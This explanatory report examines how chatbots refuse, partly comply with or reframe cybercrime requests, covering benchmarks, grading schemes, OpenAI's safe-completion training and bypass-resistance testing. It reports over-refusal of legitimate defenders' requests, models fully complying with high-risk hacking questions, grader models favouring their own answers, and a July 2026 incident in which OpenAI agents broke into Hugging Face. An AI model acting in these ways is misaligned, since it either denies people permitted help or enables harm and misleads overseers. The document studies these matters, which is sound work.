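# How chatbots respond to requests for cybercrime instructions, and why their refusals sometimes fail

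## What counts as refusing, partly complying or reframing?

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer typed requests on almost any subject. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a fitting continuation of whatever it receives. These products weren't built for crime, but they write code and persuasive prose well, and some people ask them for help with hacking or fraud. The company that runs a chatbot, called the provider, wants to withhold that help while still serving programmers, students and security staff, whose questions often look much the same.

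Requests for cybercrime help fall into a few types. Intrusion means getting into accounts, devices or networks without permission. Malware is software that damages, spies on or locks up the machine it runs on. Phishing messages trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, while other online fraud aims to take the victim's money directly. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts test requests by how the harm comes about, with separate categories for cyber compromise and for fraud and deception. Anthropic describes a similar division for the classifiers (automated filters) on its Claude Fable 5 model. These aim to stop phishing that delivers malware, but they don't cover fraud with no malware or other cyber element, some of which is handled by separate filters. A published refusal rate for "cyber" requests may therefore not include any scams.

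### Dual-use requests

Many of these requests are dual-use, meaning the answer would help both defenders and attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The request could come from a developer preparing to release a product or from an intruder looking for a way in with a stolen copy of the code.

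Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four bands, from prohibited use to benign use. Prohibited use, such as building ransomware, covers requests where attackers gain far more from an answer than defenders do. Benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and attacking passwords fall in between, as high-risk dual use, because penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break in and report what they found, do both in their ordinary work. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a chatbot usually cannot establish either from the text of a request.

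OpenAI faces the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits.

### One request, five responses

For example, a website owner might limit how many password attempts the login page accepts in a given time, then ask a chatbot how to test whether someone could get round the limit. The chatbot can respond in five ways.

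| Response | Definition | What the website owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines and gives no meaningful help towards the requested capability | A short statement that the chatbot cannot help with getting round login limits |
| Partial compliance | The model helps with the request as asked but withholds or generalises the operational detail | An account of why such limits sometimes fail, with no procedure for defeating one |
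| Reframing | The model replaces the request with a safer task and helps concretely with that | A plan for checking that the limit takes effect when it should and that the site records the failed attempts |
| Compliance | The model gives the requested capability without withholding anything material | Full instructions for getting round the limit |
| Provider block | A system outside the model stops the exchange | A notice, or nothing, and no answer written by the model |

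Partial compliance and reframing are easy to confuse. A partial answer addresses the original question vaguely, whereas a reframed answer fully addresses a different one. Refusal and reframing can also be hard to tell apart, since many refusals end by offering something safer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) treat declining with a reason and some constructive alternatives as a single way of responding. The workable test is whether the chatbot provides the safer alternative, such as a testing plan, which counts as reframing, or only offers to write it, which counts as refusal.

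A provider block is different from a refusal by the model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that an automated check may run before a response appears, and that the product may then withhold the content. OpenAI's developer guidance adds that when a check fails, the request stops and returns no text. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats a block as proof of wrongdoing, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Blocks also prevent researchers from seeing whether the model itself would have refused or complied.

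People also disagree about which response the website owner ought to get. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3R-Bench, a fixed set of 150 cybersecurity test questions. One is a real question of this kind from a public security forum, asked by someone who wanted to test their own site. Three security experts still rated it high-risk and chose refusal as the right response, because the stated purpose did not change what the answer would enable someone to do. A penetration tester with a signed contract would probably disagree with that choice.

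### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. To measure it, researchers need requests that are clearly legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 such requests from student teams defending live systems in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them. The rate reached 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means tightening a machine's settings against attack. All three models date from 2024, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

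Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the requests by eleven keywords and did not pair each one with a reworded version. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the students wanted rather than the words they used.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic builds a "safety margin" into its classifiers, blocking some harmless or low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as a benign use, but on its *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, it warns ordinary users that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Secure code review and patching known issues remain available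 to everyone.

Whether a refusal is an over-refusal depends partly on how much weight the user's purpose should carry, and researchers disagree about that. Linder and colleagues want refusal decisions to rest on the technical content of a request, since anyone can hide or invent a purpose. Uppaal and colleagues instead built a benchmark in which the right response depends on purpose. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. They expect a good model to help fully with the benign version, hold something back or reframe on the dual-use version, and refuse or redirect on the malicious one. Yuan and colleagues take a position in between. They judge mainly the content of the answer, but OpenAI's policy still calls for refusal when a user openly states an intention to do harm, even if the information itself would be allowed.

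### How graders turn responses into a refusal rate

Studies of chatbot refusals do not share a grading scheme, and their headline numbers often measure different things.

Yang and colleagues use four labels: refuse, bounded, comply and provider block. "Bounded" covers partial compliance, reframing, and cases where the chatbot asks for necessary context before going further. Uppaal and colleagues separate partial compliance from reframing. Their four modes are refusal, a high-level answer on the original topic, a concrete answer to a safer version of the task, and a direct answer. They have no category for a provider block. Campbell and colleagues distinguish flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or deflection, and generic guidance that avoids actionable detail, but count all three as "refusal".

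Suppose ten chatbots answer the website owner. Two refuse, two partly comply, two reframe, three comply, and the tenth chatbot's provider blocks the exchange. These ten responses are invented, but the rules applied to them below come from the three studies.

| Grading rule | Refusals counted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, refusals written by the model | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, adding provider blocks | 3 of 10 | 30% |
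| Uppaal and colleagues, leaving out the blocked exchange | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Campbell and colleagues, leaving out the blocked exchange, if reframed answers pass | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Campbell and colleagues, leaving out the blocked exchange, if reframed answers count as deflections | 6 of 9 | 67% |

The refusal rate more than triples from the top row to the bottom, though the same three chatbots gave the owner full instructions in every row. The last two rows differ because a reframed answer that opens with an apology fits the description of a refusal with deflection, while one that goes straight to the safer task does not. Real data show the same pattern. In Yang and colleagues' counts for 400 direct responses to ambiguous requests, the refusal rate is about 2% if only refusals written by the model count, 6% if provider blocks are included, and 25% if everything short of full compliance counts.

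In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Six of the eight models had near-zero refusal rates in web-based hacking scenarios. A refusal rate alone, however, does not distinguish an agent that did everything asked from one that did a milder version of the task.

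The measured refusal rate also depends on how graders detect refusals. Campbell and colleagues searched each response for set phrases, including statements of inability and warnings about misuse, and counted any match as a refusal. Three of the researchers then read 200 responses themselves and marked 35% as refusals, while the phrase search had marked 50%. (The sample must have had a higher share of refusals than the full set, where the search marked 12.2%.) The two methods agreed on 80% of the responses, which means that the search wrongly flagged about 35 and missed about five. Misuse warnings probably explain some of the false alarms, since a chatbot can give complete help and then add a caution. Yang and colleagues tell their graders to ignore tone and warnings and judge only the capability delivered, so they can count a response as full compliance when the phrase search would count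 it as a refusal.

### General explanation and operational guidance

Partial compliance becomes full compliance when the response includes operational guidance, meaning detail specific enough for someone to act on. A chatbot might explain to the website owner in general terms that login limits fail when a site sets them up badly. It would be giving operational guidance if it gave the steps for defeating a particular limit.

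According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI draws the line at "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for how to carry out the act can all do this. A broad overview of common car theft methods is allowed.

Linder and colleagues offer a finer scale, which rates requests by how much a full answer would contribute to an attack. Checking a codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing. Looking for common security flaws in the same code contributes a little, since an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. Writing an exploit for each flaw does the main technical work. If the model also finds targets and runs the exploits against them, it has automated most of the attack. The model moves from general explanation to operational guidance at roughly the point where it starts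 writing exploits.

A more detailed answer isn't always more dangerous. Some specific instructions are easy to find with a web search, and Linder and colleagues rate technical complexity separately because a simple answer may add little to what a user could already do. General answers can also reveal more than they appear to. Uppaal and colleagues used automated graders, which judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe.

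A grade of compliance does not mean that the answer works. Yang and colleagues did not try any of the procedures on live systems, and they state that the label indicates delivered capability, not a verified exploit. Their main grader was a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the eight models under test. Security experts reviewed 200 of the graded responses without first seeing the grader's labels, and in the end they confirmed all 200, so the labels are probably a fair record of what the responses offered. But code that looks complete can fail when someone runs it, and a target's other defences may stop an attack that would succeed elsewhere. To find out whether an attack works, researchers have to run the output in a sealed test environment and check the result, as the same group does in AnonVul, a separate benchmark for agents that hunt for software flaws.

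Grading one response at a time can also understate the risk. Linder and colleagues warn that a series of answers, each contributing little, can add up to a serious attack, and a grader who reads them separately will mark each one as minor.

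## How are chatbots trained to decide what to answer?

How the provider trained the model largely determines which of the five responses the website owner gets. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. The provider then trains it further on conversations, which makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. The model ends up with tendencies that depend on what the training rewarded, rather than a list of banned questions to check each message against.

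With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. It moved from refusal training, which centred on the user's request, to safe completion, which centres on the chatbot's answer. Yuan and colleagues, who proposed safe completion at OpenAI, describe how both methods work.

### Refusal training

Refusal training treats every request as either safe or unsafe. The model learns to answer the safe ones in full and to decline the unsafe ones, often with a one-line apology. Under OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour, a request counted as unsafe if the user sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or if it looked too much like such a request. Yuan and colleagues think this approach suited early models such as GPT-4 in 2023, which did not reason through a request before answering.

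A model trained this way learns when to refuse without learning much about what makes an answer dangerous. It has to judge intent from the wording, and people can word the same request in many ways. Yuan and colleagues twice asked o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that had gone through refusal training, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It supplied the figures when the request read like an ordinary engineering problem, but refused outright when the wording hinted a little more at a harmful purpose. The refusal did not keep the information back, because o3 had already given it in response to the neutral wording.

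The neutral wording did not prompt o3 to apply a policy it had learned. OpenAI had trained o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the company's written content policies before it answers. When o3 reasoned about the more suggestive request, it cited the policy on weapons and concluded that it had to refuse. It treated the neutral request as a technical calculation.

This problem affects cybersecurity more than most subjects because so many of its requests are dual-use. A provider that relies on refusal training can draw the boundary strictly and turn away defenders, or draw it loosely and give full answers to anyone who words a request neutrally. The student defenders studied by Campbell and colleagues probably met a strict boundary, since their requests were refused more often when they contained words such as "exploit". Neither choice lets the model answer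 a question in general terms while withholding the dangerous part.

### Safe completion, stage one: learning from examples

Like deliberative alignment, safe completion teaches the model to reason about policy, but it trains the model to use that reasoning differently. OpenAI first assigns each safety-related training prompt to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy. Each category has a written specification that describes which outputs are safe and which are unsafe.

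In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitating good examples. OpenAI produces these examples in a roundabout way:

1. It takes a prompt and attaches the relevant specification, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the specification, acts as judge and discards examples with unsafe answers.
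4. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompt and trains the new model on what is left: the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

The final training examples omit the specification, but the reasoning in them still refers to it, so the new model has to learn the rules well enough to apply them without seeing them. In one training example published by Yuan and colleagues, a user asks about getting away with shoplifting. In the reasoning, highly actionable instructions are identified as off limits, and the answer declines the request, explains why and suggests saving up for the item.

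Deliberative alignment asked the model to choose between complying and refusing. The examples for safe completion show three response modes:

- A direct answer deals with the whole question, when the question is harmless.
- A high-level answer gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright.
- A refusal with redirection declines, gives a short reason and offers constructive alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

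Yuan and colleagues use "safe-completion" for both the training method and one of its outputs, the high-level answer. A direct answer is compliance as defined earlier, and a high-level answer is usually partial compliance. A refusal with redirection can count as either a refusal or a reframing.

### Stage two: the reward

The model starts by learning from imitation, then goes through a second stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage it writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Two models built for scoring, called reward models, each give a number between 0 and 1.

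The safety score, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy. A fully compliant answer gets 1, a severe or clear violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, *h*, can be high for either of two reasons. The answer may do what the user asked, which Yuan and colleagues call direct helpfulness. Or it may serve the user's wider goals and well-being through relevant alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal, which they call indirect helpfulness. Both reward models look at the prompt and the final answer, and the reward is the product of their scores:

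r = h × s

Suppose the website owner's question about login limits comes up in training, and the policy treats full instructions for bypassing a limit as a severe violation. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Candidate answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Overview that leaks some operational detail | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
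| Reframed answer, such as a defensive testing plan | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The full answer gets a reward of 0, however useful the owner would have found it, because its helpfulness score is multiplied by a safety score of 0. Averaging the two scores instead would give it 0.5, nearly as much as the 0.6 for a bare refusal. The reframed answer gets a much higher reward than the others, so training on many such prompts would gradually make the model favour answers like it. On a harmless request, almost any sensible response has a safety score of 1, so the reward depends only on helpfulness and a needless refusal scores badly.

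The table also shows that the leaky overview earns a higher reward than the bare refusal. With these helpfulness scores, this holds as long as the overview's safety score is above about 0.29 (0.2 divided by 0.7). So if a model hasn't yet found a good reframing for some type of request, training would push it towards leaking a little rather than refusing outright. Refusal training wouldn't do this for a request marked unsafe, because it rewards the correct refusal itself.

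The result also depends heavily on the safety grader. If it missed most of the leaked detail and scored the overview at 0.9, the overview's reward would rise to 0.63, above that of the reframed answer. Training would then teach the model to write overviews that look general but contain usable detail. Uppaal and colleagues found that many high-level answers to dual-use requests were unsafe, which suggests that this is a real possibility. A later section covers the independent tests of partial answers.

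These scores are calculated only during training, where they shape the model. Afterwards, the chatbot produces the kind of answer that scored well in training, which is one reason it can get an unfamiliar request wrong.

### Where the policy draws the line

The safety score measures answers against OpenAI's policy on illicit wrongdoing, which the company rewrote around "meaningful facilitation", the threshold described earlier, when it moved to safe completion. The test is now what the answer would make easier, rather than what the user asked for. Requests close to the threshold are "allowed (with restrictions)", so the model may give a high-level summary or general good practice where it would once have refused.

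Because of the change, neutral wording no longer helped with the pyrotechnics question put to o3, and GPT-5 still declined to give the figures. It pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

Intent still matters in one situation: if a user openly states a wish to do harm, the chatbot should refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes the same rule and explains that helping someone who has announced an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it.

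The *Model Spec* gives the example of a question about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should answer if the user only asks for the volume, since this is school geometry, but it should refuse if the user says they want to build the bomb and need to buy enough explosive. OpenAI also lists it as a violation if the model refuses to discuss the bomb but still gives the volume of "a sphere".

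This makes the response depend partly on wording again, since a user can leave out the harmful purpose. But the consequences are smaller than they were for o3, because a user who hides their intent gets only what the policy allows everyone, which doesn't include operational guidance if the training has worked.

### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from real ChatGPT use, all on safety-related subjects. Of these, 67% involved illicit wrongdoing, a category that includes cybercrime, biological threats and ordinary crime. The published results don't separate the cyber prompts. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another model then graded the answers as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness: 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for general safety education, 3 for a partial answer or useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer.

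The researchers made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and varied only the style of safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many ways, including general ability, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to safe completion alone.

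| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | Similar overall, slightly lower for illicit requests | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher |

The dual-use row is the best evidence for the method. Refusal training should do worst on these prompts because their wording reveals the least about intent, yet results on them improved in the controlled pair, where only the training method differed. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive because it mostly comes from replacing GPT-style apologies with refusals that include explanations or alternatives. The training rewarded these additions, and the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest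 possible mark.

The small drop in safety on malicious illicit prompts matters more for cybercrime. It appeared in the controlled pair, where the style of safety training was the only intended difference, so safe completion itself is the likely cause. The reward in the invented example would also lead to such a drop if the model sometimes replaced a clean refusal with an overview that gave too much away. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity.

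Some evidence supports this. A model graded the unsafe answers by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In both comparisons, the unsafe answers from the safe-completion model shifted from the moderate and high grades towards low and negligible. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. It is unknown whether the shift is as large for hacking or fraud.

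Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated graders. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Answers rated safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
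| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of answers that reviewers rated plainly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5. Reviewers still placed about one in ten of GPT-5's answers on the unsafe side of the scale. These prompts were about illicit subjects, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower.

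OpenAI trained these models, wrote the policy, chose the prompts and built the automated graders. The outside reviewers are a partial check, since they used their own judgement of what was safe. Other researchers would struggle to repeat the study because the prompts came from ChatGPT users' conversations. The direction of the results is believable, particularly for dual-use prompts, but the exact figures need outside confirmation and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

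### What has changed since GPT-5

OpenAI still judges its models by safe completion. The main safety measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions broke the policy. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters used in the finished product, and it deliberately picks conversations that earlier models handled badly. It reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation.

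A refusal counts as a safe completion, so a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. OpenAI therefore also measures how helpful the model is on legitimate requests, and says Astra improved on both measures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release also claims progress when the model can use tools, for example in handling requests to commit fraud. Evaluators of such cases need to check what the model did as well as what it wrote, because it may write a refusal after it has already sent the messages.

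OpenAI has used a newer kind of training that lets it adjust which requests Astra refuses. For users flagged as potentially high-risk, the company can make the model more cautious and extend that caution to more dual-use subjects. Two people could therefore send Astra the same request and get different answers because of what OpenAI knows about their accounts.

The other is training against bypasses. OpenAI uses attacker models to write attempts at getting past the safeguards, and includes some of these attempts in training. In its tests of fixed bypass attempts, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar attempts. It reports high refusal rates on these tests. The later sections on direct requests and longer conversations examine how well such resistance holds up.

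For advanced cyber work, OpenAI has also gone back to plainer refusals. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, as part of its response to a July 2026 incident in which its own AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Campus Technology reported that the public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which suggests that OpenAI can still decide under safe completion that some tasks have no acceptable partial version.

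### The written rules

A provider's published rules show what it was aiming for in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The provisions below come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI added principles for teenage users that December (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and context can override them. The two rules that matter most for cybercrime are root rules, so neither a user nor a company building a chatbot on an OpenAI model can override them with an instruction.

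One rule covers information hazards. The model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should answer factually and leave out step-by-step instructions. Under the other rule, the model should refuse requests for help with illicit behaviour, including requests to improve a plan the user has already written.

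Neither rule names hacking or malware. The *Model Spec* lists cyber weapons among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate, but it doesn't define them. Anthropic's published bands name individual tasks, so a security worker can look one up and get a fair idea of the answer to expect. With the *Model Spec*, they would have to work it out from general principles.

Fraud gets even less attention in the *Model Spec*. OpenAI bans spam and scams in its usage policies, which users must follow, but it concedes that such violations are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour. The harm depends on how someone uses the text, since the same payment reminder can be ordinary office work or part of a scam. OpenAI says it deals with these violations mainly through systems outside the model.

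### Unverified context

People who ask for cyber help often explain why they need it. OpenAI's rules deal with good explanations and bad ones quite differently.

OpenAI says the model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Users don't have to justify their questions, and the model should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI accepts that some people will take advantage of this. In its example, the model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could pose as the shopkeeper. OpenAI treats that as misuse by the user rather than a fault in the model, and it can penalize the user's account.

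A user's good explanation for a request should not get the model to provide anything that the content rules restrict. OpenAI states that these rules have no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. The one allowance is that the model may translate or summarise restricted material that the user pastes in, because the user already has it, but it shouldn't fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for harm. So it could summarise a phishing email that someone had received, but it shouldn't make the email more convincing for a person who planned to send it.

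So a user's stated purpose can lead the model to help less, but it shouldn't get them any restricted detail. Under these rules, the website owner should get an explanation of why login limits fail but no procedure for defeating one, whether or not they say the site is theirs. If they said that the site belonged to a former employer and they wanted revenge, the model should refuse. A penetration tester with a real contract should get the same answer as the owner, because the model can't verify the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both handle this outside the conversation, through verified access. A later section covers how much claimed credentials sway the models in practice.

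The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its released models don't yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published specifications, also found significant gaps. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, even though the *Model Spec* told it not to. The rules on cyber requests leave the model far more to interpret than the clear rule against flattery did.

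## How often do chatbots refuse when asked directly?

Chatbots rarely refuse outright when asked a real security question with no preamble. In one part of their 3R-Bench tests, Yang and colleagues sent 75 questions, a third of them high-risk, to each of eight models. The models refused 4% of the time and gave a partial or reframed answer 17% of the time. Providers blocked another 5% of requests. The models complied fully 74% of the time overall, and 51% of the time on high-risk questions.

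How worrying that is depends on what people had asked.

### How the researchers chose the questions

The questions come from Security StackExchange, a public site where users ask and answer security questions. Yang and colleagues started with 66,443 records. After merging duplicates and setting aside catalogue entries about known flaws, they had 13,866 questions in people's own words. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model they later tested, to help screen out fragments and questions that couldn't be understood because context was missing.

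From what remained, the researchers picked 300 questions to cover a range of tasks and risks. Three security experts reviewed each one separately and then discussed their disagreements. A question stayed in only if all three agreed on it, which left 50 at each of three levels:

- Benign questions have a clear defensive, educational, administrative or authorised purpose.
- Ambiguous questions involve a dual-use capability, or leave out whose system it is and whether the user has permission.
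- High-risk questions seek operational help that could directly enable harm such as unauthorised access, stolen credentials or malware.

If a user mentioned that the server was their own, the researchers treated this as a claim and not as proof of permission.

Requiring the experts to agree makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the questions they disagree on, which are the hardest for a chatbot to decide. All three experts belonged to the research team, so the labels reflect one group's view of where the limits should be.

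People rarely announce a crime on a public forum, and other users have probably answered many of these questions already. A full answer to a high-risk question may therefore repeat information that has been online for years. The 51% figure is not an estimate of how often a chatbot would help someone who asked outright for help with a crime.

### Results by risk level and model

Each model received each of the 75 questions once, in an empty conversation with no tools or extra instructions. Together, the models complied fully with 199 of 200 benign requests, 144 of 200 ambiguous ones and 102 of 200 high-risk ones.

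The benign result looks very different from the 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found among student defenders. Their study used models from 2024 and a phrase search that overcounted refusals. The requests also differed, since the students' included malware analysis, while 3R-Bench's experts picked benign questions because their purpose was plain. Over-refusal may have declined since 2024, but these two studies can't establish that.

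Models differed much more on the other questions. The table gives the outcomes for the 75 mixed questions, and its last column covers all 50 ambiguous questions, 25 of which are also among the 75. "Partial" stands for Yang and colleagues' "bounded" label, which includes reframed answers. The last three models come from Chinese developers.

| Model | Refused (of 75) | Partial (of 75) | Complied (of 75) | Blocked (of 75) | Complied, ambiguous only (of 50) |
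|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 72 | 0 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 11 | 44 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 26 | 39 | 10 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 25 | 49 | 0 | 33 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 15 | 14 | 46 | 0 | 33 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 18 | 57 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0 | 4 | 71 | 0 | 48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 complied fully with all but three of the 75 questions, so it complied fully with at least 22 of the 25 high-risk ones. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3-Next complied fully with at least 21.

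A single refusal rate can be misleading. MiniMax M2.5 refused 15 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol refused one, but counting provider blocks as refusals raises Sol's total to 20 and leaves MiniMax's at 15. Even so, the two models gave almost the same number of full answers, 44 for Sol and 46 for MiniMax. If a researcher dropped the blocked questions as technical failures, Sol would look much more permissive, because it complied with 79% of the rest, compared with 61% for MiniMax.

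A refusal rate can hide partial answers. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra both had a refusal rate of 0% on the 50 ambiguous questions, but Opus complied fully with 47 of them and Terra with only 25. Terra gave partial or reframed answers to another 21, and the remaining four were blocked.

The number of blocked requests also varied between models from the same company. OpenAI blocked 19 of the 75 requests to Sol, ten to Terra and none to Luna. It may apply its automated checks more strictly to some models than to others. If so, a figure for "OpenAI's models" would depend heavily on which one the researchers used.

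Each model answered each of the 50 questions only once, so a difference of three or four between two models in the table could easily be chance. The totals for all eight models are steadier. When Yang and colleagues compared three rounds of answers to ten of the ambiguous questions, the models together complied 63, 67 and 66 times out of 80.

These results cover text answers to single messages. The same researchers found that earlier messages in a conversation change the rates, and other groups have tested agents. Later sections discuss both.

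### From benchmark models to current products

OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their cyber safeguards since releasing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so direct requests to these models may well be refused or blocked more often than the table shows.

The safe completion rate in OpenAI's system card for Astra can't establish how often chatbots refuse direct requests. OpenAI measured the rate itself, and a safe partial answer scores as well as a refusal, so a model could improve its rate while refusing less often.

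A chat app can also behave differently from the model it runs on. Yang and colleagues queried the hosted models directly, without the instructions and filters that a company may add to its own app. In an audit of online harms, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT's app tested safer than its API, the interface through which other software uses the model, and that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, blocked harmful requests before the model could respond. The audit did not cover cybercrime, but apps and APIs could differ in how they handle those requests too.

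### What people ask in practice

A third of the questions in 3R-Bench are high-risk by design, so its overall rates don't describe everyday use. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations between real users and chatbots, for prompts about security and privacy. They found 14,727 among the 1.7 million English prompts left after filtering, or less than 1%. They sorted these into nine topics and read 50 prompts from each.

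Of those 450 prompts, 31 (6.9%) asked for help with something harmful or offensive. Nine were aimed at a person, nine at a computer system and six at a platform's rules. They varied in seriousness. One user wanted help building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, while another wanted to open a private browsing window on a computer where their organisation had disabled it. By comparison, 150 prompts were general knowledge questions and 53 were about defending against an attack or a scam.

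The true share of harmful requests could be higher or lower than 6.9%. Kim and colleagues read the same number of prompts from each topic, which gave rare topics as much weight as common ones. They also removed conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic and prompts that opened with familiar bypass phrases, which probably excluded some of the worst requests. WildChat's users may also be atypical, because they came through a website popular with AI developers.

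How often models fully comply depends on the mix of requests, even if the models' behavior stays the same. Suppose that 93 of every 100 security questions were benign and seven were high-risk, and that models responded as they did in 3R-Bench. Roughly four of the 100 would get less than full compliance, compared with 26 of every 100 in the balanced test.

Kim and colleagues did not send the 31 harmful prompts to any model. For the second part of the study, they chose 270 prompts from people seeking advice and sent each one ten times to five models. Three of the models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, also graded every answer, including their own. On a scale from 1 to 10, average quality ranged from 6.71 for Meta's Llama 4 to 8.67 for GPT-5.5. These scores mostly measure whether the advice was correct and complete, so they can't be converted into refusal rates.

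A few of the 270 prompts called for a refusal, but the models didn't always refuse. When users asked how to get round a school's or platform's restrictions, Llama 4 sometimes told them. The graders disagreed about how often it did so. Of the same ten answers, Claude marked one as breaking the ethical criteria, Gemini marked three and GPT-5.5 marked five.

Two of the graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, were also biased toward their own answers. Each gave its own the highest average score, so Kim and colleagues averaged the three graders' scores. The 3R-Bench results call for some caution too, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own answers as well as other models'. The risk of bias is probably smaller there because Sol judged what an answer contained, not how good it was. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently graded 64 of the same responses, its grades matched Sol's on 60.

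### The Reuters phishing test

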